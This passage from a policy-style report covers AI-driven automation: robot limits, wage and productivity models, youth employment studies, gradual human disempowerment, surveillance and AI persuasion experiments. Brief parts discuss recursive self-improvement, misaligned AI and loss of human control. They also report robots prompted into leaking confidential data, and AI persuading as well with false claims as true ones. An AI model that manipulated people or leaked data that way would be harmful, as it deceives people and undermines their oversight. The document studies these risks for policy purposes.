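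The same facts alarm some readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government should treat an explosion in AI capability as a serious possibility but should not base its budget on one.

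### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

AI progress on computer-based tasks does not automatically carry over to robots. The vision-language-action models described earlier are the main attempt to transfer it.

Suppose somebody tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. A camera takes a picture, and software converts small patches of the picture and the words of the instruction into tokens, the units that the robot's AI model processes. The model then predicts the next tokens, which stand for movements rather than words, such as shifting the gripper two centimetres left, tilting it slightly or closing it. RT-2, an early model that Google DeepMind released in 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave every step its own token. Ordinary control software works out how far each joint must turn, the arm moves, and the camera takes another picture. This cycle often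 repeats several times a second.

Because the model has already learned from internet text and images what cups and sinks look like, engineers need robot data mainly to teach it how to move.

But that data is scarce. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had made a comparable record of how people grip, push and fold things. Engineers often collect examples by steering robots by remote control, so every minute of data takes a person's time. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many laboratories pooled in 2023, holds about a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, a tiny amount compared with the text used to train a chatbot. Perlo and colleagues report that open datasets and learning from other kinds of data partly ease the shortage. They also expect a feedback loop in which robots in use produce data that improves the next robots.

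Robots can practice in simulation without wear or breakage, but this leads to the reality gap mentioned earlier. A simulator only approximates how cloth folds, how a wet plate slips and how sunlight confuses a camera, so a robot trained in one will make slightly wrong movements. Trial and error in the real world is accurate but slow, and a failed attempt may break something. The training method behind the recent gains in coding is therefore harder to apply to robots.

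Hands are another obstacle, because of both their hardware and the difficulty of controlling them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". It also mentions a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside, although its source is a paid advertisement by the manufacturer. A human surgeon controls that robot, which suggests that precise hardware exists but robots lack the ability to control it. Cheap, durable hands with a good sense of touch are still hard to make. Battery life is also a limit. The maker of the G1, a small Chinese humanoid, advertises about two hours of operation per charge, a quarter of an eight-hour shift.

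### Why 99% is not good enough

Of the obstacles to deploying robots, unreliability is the hardest to see in a demonstration. Suppose a hypothetical robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and a job such as clearing and cleaning a hotel bathroom takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the robot would succeed on about 60% of its attempts (0.99^50). In a hotel with 100 rooms, staff would have to fix about 40 bathrooms a day.

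Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing the job to about 95%. To finish 99 jobs in 100, the robot must get each step right about 99.98% of the time, which means failing only once in 5,000 steps. A filmed demonstration needs only one good attempt out of several, so an impressive video is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in deployment.

The calculation is harsh because it treats every mistake as final, but a person who drops a towel picks it up again. If the hypothetical robot noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, its 99% success rate would in effect be 99.9%. Progress in spotting errors may therefore matter as much as progress in avoiding them.

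### Robots and driverless taxis in use

Most of the robots already doing useful work in large numbers are older types. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and about 4.7 million were in operation worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Its count includes robots that repeat fixed movements without advanced AI. The federation expected installations of around 575,000 in 2025. Yearly installations had barely changed since 2022, while AI models went from answering simple questions to writing software.

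Humanoid robots are growing much faster from a tiny base. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, mostly from Chinese makers. Many buyers were laboratories, universities and event organisers, and some robots went to centres that use them to record training data. Shipment figures therefore don't show whether the robots replaced any work. Hours of paid work per machine would be a better measure, but makers rarely publish them.

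Driverless taxis provide stronger evidence because passengers are paying for a useful service. Waymo, an American company with the same parent as Google, provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. Baidu, a Chinese company, reported that its Apollo Go service provided 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Uber alone handles more than 250 million trips a week, mostly with human drivers, so driverless services still provide a very small share of rides. They have also needed years of mapping and testing in each of the first cities, and remote staff to help cars that get stuck.

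Cost helps explain why. Suppose a warehouse robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year (these numbers are also invented).

| Cost per hour of operation (invented figures) | One supervisor for five robots | One supervisor per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price spread over 20,000 hours | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Power, repairs and software, $10,000 a year | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Supervisor at $30 an hour | $6.00 | $30.00 |
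| Total | $13.50 | $37.50 |

The cost of using a robot depends more on how many people watch it than on its purchase price, but speed also matters. If the robot works half as fast as a person, the cheaper arrangement costs $27 for the work a person does in an hour, compared with $25 for the worker. A small firm that could keep the robot busy for only 1,000 hours a year would pay even more per hour, because it would spread the purchase price and repairs over fewer hours.

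### Machines that build machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these limits to give way, and quickly once they start to. Machines make factory workers more productive, but people still have to run, repair or supply them, so a shortage of workers limits how much a country gains from adding equipment. They argue that if AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, robots could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory. The industrial base would then grow by itself, with each doubling providing the means for another.

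In one toy calculation, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are always making new factories while the rest produce other goods. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. The two-year figure is based on current construction times. High-tech factories now take one to three years to build, and Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. Prices might also fall as manufacturers gain experience, as they have for solar panels, whose cost drops by about a fifth each time total production doubles.

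Their estimate of a robot's profitability is more optimistic than the one above. They assume that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year, does the job just as well and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in under six months. The half-speed robot from the table does about $50,000 worth of work a year and costs $34,000 to run and supervise. At the remaining $16,000 a year, repaying the purchase price takes more than six years, but the robot lasts only five. Both sets of numbers are invented, so neither is a forecast, but they show that a robot's profitability depends heavily on its speed and how much supervision it needs.

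It also depends on replacing *nearly all* skilled labour. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning, a few tasks that still need people would hold back everything else. They acknowledge that people would have to build the first capable robots, so growth would start gradually. On permits, they reply that a single country willing to waive them would soon have most of the world's industry. That may be true of a country with the land, energy and minerals, so other governments have a reason to watch robot production abroad as well as at home. But the installation figures up to 2025 show no sign of such growth starting, and physical automation lags behind office automation in GO-Science's two most disruptive scenarios.

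### Will diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, made the main case for slow change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They argue that laboratories invent methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. In their view, each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest.

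Their leading example is the electric motor. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with one big motor changed little. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings so that each machine could have its own small motor, and then reorganised the work around the new layout. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to test a diagnostic tool on their own patients before they rely on it. The same applies on a smaller scale to the hotel bathroom, where a tool that fails too often needs somebody to check its work.

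Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. A chatbot needs no new building or wiring, and employees can start using one before their employer has a policy, though redesigning a firm around AI is much harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, emphasized this informal use in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its response to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had already answered part of this argument by noting that many people try AI but spend few of their working hours on it.

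AI developers offer the best evidence that organisations can reorganise within months. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. But these developers have the most skilled users, unusually cheap access to the tools, and work that a computer can often check, so a county council or a building firm will probably change far more slowly.

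The most important disagreement is about whether future AI could do the work of introducing itself into firms. A model that could study a firm's records, redesign its procedures, train the staff and correct its own errors would remove some of the delays that slowed electrification. The November results on judgement suggest that present systems cannot do this dependably. Regulators, building work, union agreements and customers who want to deal with a person would still slow the adoption of even a much better model. Adoption seems likely to take decades in hospitals and construction, and perhaps only years in software and customer service.

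### How many firms use AI?

Official surveys show firms' use of AI rising quickly from a low level. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was about 55% among large firms and about 17% among small ones. The US Census Bureau asked a narrower question, whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025.

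These surveys count a firm as using AI whether one person drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs the whole claims department. Most firms in both surveys still did not use AI after two years of heavy publicity, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view on timing. But the share of American firms using AI more than doubled in those two years, and the large European firms that use AI most employ many office workers.

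## What could happen to jobs, wages and economic growth?

Firms that adopt AI usually hand some of a worker's tasks to software and seldom replace a whole job at once. The effect on employment depends partly on the tasks that remain, so economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, for example, searches case law, drafts letters, phones clients and files papers at court. A language model may take over the drafting while a person still makes the calls.

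Economists call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement". On its own, displacement lowers the demand for workers. But automation also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. It creates new tasks too, such as checking what the machine has written. Employment falls only if displacement outweighs the work that lower prices and new tasks create.

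An imaginary firm employs twenty clerks to prepare 1,000 wills a month. It charges $200 per will, of which $120 pays the clerks. Software that costs $10 per will then halves the clerks' work, so the firm can charge $150 and needs only ten clerks. To keep all twenty, it would have to sell 2,000 wills a month, but a 25% price cut is unlikely to double demand. Each customer saves $50, and spending it on something else, such as restaurant meals, creates work, though probably not for the ten clerks the firm no longer needs. In other trades, demand responds more to price cuts, as it did for software after COBOL.

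New tasks are harder to predict. Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that most new jobs only recombine old mental operations. The new job of writing prompts for chatbots, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines learn to do each of those things, they can do the new job as well, so even though earlier technologies created new jobs, AI may not create them for people.

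### When wages rise and when they fall

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs some of every task, just as a restaurant needs clean plates no matter how cheaply it can cook. When machines take over the cooking, the restaurant can serve more meals, washing up becomes the bottleneck, and the people who do it can ask for higher pay. But the cooks now compete for those jobs, which pushes pay down.

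The balance depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and computers) the economy has. With one unit of labour and the values that Korinek and Suh choose, the wage is

*w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²*

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and A is a constant for general productivity. They start with Φ at 0.608 and K at 4.6, so that workers receive 66% of national income. This percentage is the labour share. Φ starts so high because it includes everything that machines already do, such as arithmetic. The table below puts other values into the formula and sets the starting wage at 100.

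| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |

If capital stays the same, further automation lowers wages, because automation starts slightly past the level at which wages peak. If capital doubles, workers earn more than they did at the start even when machines can do 80% of tasks. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages are more likely to fall when automation is fast, since factories and power stations take years to build. With the original amount of capital, once machines can do about 82% of tasks, so few tasks need a person that people end up doing the same work as machines, for what a machine would cost.

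Everyone in this model finds work at some wage. In reality, minimum wages, benefits and long commutes would leave some people without a job, so part of the fall in wages would probably show up as unemployment instead. Korinek and Suh also simplify by treating all workers as identical. When the model allows for different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation devalues most people's work.

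Robots matter because physical work is the main alternative for displaced office workers. As long as people still do most of it, an insurance clerk who loses a job can become a care assistant, a delivery driver or an electrician's apprentice. The move may mean lower pay, and thousands of clerks moving at once would hold down wages for people already in those jobs, but the clerks could still find work. Capable robots would take away that option and limit what physical jobs pay. The half-speed warehouse robot described earlier costs $27 for the work a person does in an hour. If that fell to $15, few warehouses would pay a picker much more than $15.

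### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, used the task model in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to estimate how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each.

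Acemoglu based his calculation on other researchers' estimates. One study estimated that AI could do or speed up about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Another found that only 23% of such tasks would be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments with professional writers and customer-service agents, AI saved an average of about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and his adjusted ten-year figure is below 0.53%.

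The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first row below is Acemoglu's, and the others use invented values.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| All of the 19.9% are profitable to automate | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI can help with half of all tasks, and 80% of those are profitable | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
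| The same, but AI saves 60% of labour costs | 40% | 32% | 12.8% |

The scenario in the last row would add about 1.2% a year to the growth that would have happened anyway, nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure. This estimate is rough because the theorem is most accurate for small changes.

The 23% figure looks like the weakest input. It comes from research on computer vision, such as cameras that inspect products, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. An office can rent a language model for a small fee per document, so many more office tasks have probably become profitable to automate since then. But people have to check the work, correcting a failure can cost more than the attempt saved, and the experiments measured single tasks under good conditions. Acemoglu also leaves out AI that speeds up science, which he doesn't expect to matter much within ten years. If it did, his method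 would miss most of the gain.

### What if machines could do every task?

Korinek and Suh get far more dramatic results from the same kind of model. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" defines AGI as machines being able to do every task humans can, which takes 20 years in its baseline AGI scenario. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. In a more aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In both, owners of capital become much richer and the labour share shrinks towards zero, which would also cut the revenue of governments that rely on taxing pay.

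A fourth scenario is closer to a world in which AI automates offices long before robots can do most physical work. Machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again, which is too late for someone who loses a job at 55.

The two AGI scenarios differ from Acemoglu's estimate mainly in the share of tasks that machines can take over, and how soon. He assumes AI will affect 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while the scenarios have machines doing all tasks within five or twenty years. Korinek and Suh took those dates from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, not from data. Each calculation mostly reflects its starting assumption about how fast automation will happen, so neither is evidence about that speed.

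In the longer run, it matters whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh's argument for a maximum is that the brain has finite computing power, so a machine with enough computing power could eventually match all of it. If there is no maximum, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. With their numbers, this happens as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, far above the 1% in their business-as-usual scenario. A society could also choose to keep some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation down would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing share of the output it could otherwise produce.

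Growth of 18% a year doubles an economy in a little over four years, which would require building mines, power stations and factories faster than any large country ever has. Scarce resources could prevent such growth. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that earns a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even at the business-as-usual pace. That result is a reason to be wary of the model, since land and minerals were limited throughout the twentieth century and wages still rose.

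### What industrial robots did to local employment

Industrial robots provide the best historical evidence because they have been in factories long enough for economists to trace their effects. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some had many car and electronics plants, where robots spread quickly, and others had few.

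Simply comparing American areas that have more robots with those that have fewer could mislead, because a local industry might buy robots when it is already in trouble. The researchers therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict how many each American area would get. European adoption is unlikely to depend on local economic conditions in a place like Detroit.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot. These national figures come from a model of trade between areas, which allows for the benefits that other areas get from cheaper goods. In a direct comparison, areas with more robots did worse than areas with fewer by nearly twice as much, but this comparison cannot by itself show how many jobs the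 country lost.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues did a similar study in Germany, which had far more robots per worker, and found no loss of total employment. Each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing factory workers mostly kept their jobs, while young people found fewer openings there. Strong unions and works councils may explain part of the difference from the United States. If so, the same machines can do more damage in some countries than in others, depending on their institutions. However, both studies cover robots that repeated a few fixed movements and could not have taken over the service jobs as well.

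### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Chatbots have been in offices for only about four years, so researchers are looking for early signs of their effects on jobs. A common method, according to Brookings, combines scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could do or already does with records of how many people work in it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies this method to records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

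The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

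The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. They parted with young workers no more often in those jobs than in others. Rules that make employers warn staff of layoffs don't help graduates who can't get hired. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highest-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to see how people use AI in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had the model do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it to help them work. One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and supports the judgement people get from experience.

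Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they describe a pattern and do not estimate what AI caused. Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT, and they did unusually well during the pandemic. Young workers in the most exposed jobs have since lost roughly 30 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed. Of that loss, 13 points only reverse the pandemic gains. The other 17 take these workers below their position in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal would not explain.

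Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI falls from 18 to 9 points, and in a second sample it is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what universities teach, this adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Occupations with few graduates show a similar pattern, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

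The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for young Americans in general, though its direction is probably right.

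### Or was it remote work?

Other countries have seen a similar fall in hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires going to early-career workers is now 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The figures come from *The Broken Ladder* by Lambert and Schindler (2026), who think many researchers have blamed the wrong technology for the decline.

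The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the same ones that people can do from home. Rankings of jobs by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and janitors near the bottom. Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners, because it makes them harder to supervise and slows their learning. Firms hire trainees partly for the experienced workers they will become, so slower learning makes trainees a less valuable investment.

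Lambert and Schindler tested AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors.

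The effects of two measures that overlap this much are hard to separate, and the calculation tends to attribute more of the effect to whichever one researchers have measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the errors in the AI measure would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. They don't claim that AI has had no effect. Their data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring, so a fall in both would not show up.

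When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work, the gap in their data fell only from 18 to 15 points. They repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that exposure to AI predicted fewer young hires. They attributed the disagreement to the data, since ADP records whom firms pay and those workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler infer seniority from online CVs and job titles.

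Remote work probably explains much of the early fall in junior hiring, and AI may explain more of the recent part. Harvard's David Deming points out, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, which suggests another cause. Employ America, a research group, notes that recent graduates were losing ground to other workers years before firms used AI widely. But most of the shift to remote work was over by 2023, and the gap in the ADP data was still widening in the year to June 2026.

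The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives two other reasons to doubt that AI is to blame. The first is that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This suggests that a weak market for all young workers is part of the cause. The second is that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. This is less persuasive, because an occupation can grow overall while firms fill its vacancies with experienced people, which is what the payroll records show.

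A more direct approach is to ask workers whether they use AI and track what happens to them, as Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did in Denmark by linking surveys to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that the pair found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Because they didn't have to infer AI use from job titles, their results avoid the confusion with remote work. But the study only runs to late 2024, before agents could do hours of work on their own. And if employers respond mainly by hiring fewer beginners, job openings could shrink without changing the earnings or hours of people already in work.

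## What could change in society beyond the economy?

Work gives people influence as well as wages. If Harari is right that states looked after people because they needed soldiers and workers, people could lose some of that influence once machines did most of the work, even if the state paid them a comfortable income. AI could also change how people form opinions, whom they spend time with, and what they will tolerate from the companies that build it. Researchers have run large experiments on persuasion, but they have mostly arguments and history on the loss of influence.

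### Could people lose influence gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes it. Jedlička (2026) describes and criticises this argument in *Why do we need social singularity*.

One argument is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. In this scenario, AI systems overtake human experts in many fields at once. Firms replace workers and then managers, so people lose both their income and their say in what the economy produces. AI also generates most of what people read and watch, and some of it exploits human weaknesses. Government offices hand over casework, then drafting, then decisions, until the state works efficiently but has little need of the public. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, a government funded by taxes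 on data centres has less reason to listen to citizens who earn nothing.

There is some historical evidence that rulers share power when they need ordinary people's help. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviewed research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when leaders needed soldiers and taxes. The evidence for other explanations is weaker. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and a factory owner who backed universal schooling might have waited decades for any benefit. But the review concentrated on transitions led by rulers and left out revolutions, which makes rulers' calculations look more important. The vote has also outlasted the conditions that helped to produce it. Britain, for example, stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and lowered the voting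 age nine years later.

The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their users would reject, or end with a few people holding the power. If AI systems did what people asked, citizens without jobs could have them invest their savings, and governments could tax what the machines earned. Makers of culture would still have to please the people with money to buy their work.

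*Also very rough response* replied that investments and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. The paper also pointed out that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him.

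The main disagreement is about whether formal power still matters when nobody needs the people who hold it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true, but the vote matters less if ministers only approve what their AI systems recommend. Governments therefore have to decide whom those systems obey. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up merely approving their decisions, and if they obey a president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

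Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. People react to what they expect, too. Customers who believe a bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, before the technology arrives. These reactions are a strong reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness. They are less reassuring about the outcome, because strikes and refusals to serve lose much of their force once machines can do the work.

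Some researchers look for smaller losses of control that are already visible in chatbot use. *Who's in Charge* (2026) counts cases where relying on a chatbot distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, but not cases where they follow good advice. These smaller losses differ from the lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though a habit of deferring to machines could make that loss more likely.

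### What do moving cameras add to surveillance?

Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informants. Software that can interpret video and speech reduces the number of people needed, and robots and vehicles carry cameras from place to place.

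Perlo and colleagues warn that people inside governments or companies could use private data from robots to track individuals around the clock and suppress dissent. Outsiders might obtain the data too, since researchers have used simple prompts to get commercial robots to reveal confidential information. Perlo and colleagues' discussion of these risks lists possible harms without measuring them and mostly leaves out police and military uses.

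Driverless taxis film the street in order to drive, and police have found a use for the footage too. San Francisco police told officers in a 2022 training document that autonomous vehicles record their surroundings continuously and could help with investigations. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Catching that driver would benefit the public, but nobody had approved using driverless taxis as moving police cameras.

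City governments have sometimes reversed decisions to use police robots. New York's police gave up a leased robot dog in 2021 after protests, then brought robot dogs back two years later. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then withdrew that permission about a week later.

It is unclear how much robots with cameras would add to surveillance, since phones and fixed cameras already reveal where most people go. Robots that use force might matter more. Officers can hesitate or refuse an order to attack a crowd, but a robot would refuse only if someone had designed it to. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the East German regime fell within weeks. No government has yet put down a mass protest with robots, so their effect remains conjecture.

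### Can AI out-argue people?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system. They were not told which, and the chat typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

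The researchers gave their human persuaders a good chance. Most could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers | Did best among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
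| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations at work | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI kept a lead of about four points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor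 at recognizing when their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

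Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level they could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. A campaign might still benefit from reaching voters in the last week before an election, but it would have to hold their attention. These participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and most people would probably close the window. The experiments also provide little evidence about persuasion through speech or between people who know each other.

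A government might worry more about who runs persuasive AI systems than about any single conversation with them. If wealthy campaigns get the most persuasive systems, they gain an advantage over rivals with better arguments. If everyone gets them, the companies that build the models may decide which positions the models will produce arguments for. Hackenburg and colleagues also see possible benefits, since cheap persuasion could help small charities and accurate systems could leave voters better informed.

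### Forged evidence and fading skills

Synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, sound and video, can also mislead people. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a convincing fake news report showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, withdrawing from the race. She still won easily, but a similar fake might change the result of a closer election.

Fakes also help liars deny real evidence, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widespread, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

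Relying on machines can also weaken people's own abilities. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the rate at which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and a heavier workload or different patients might explain part of the fall.

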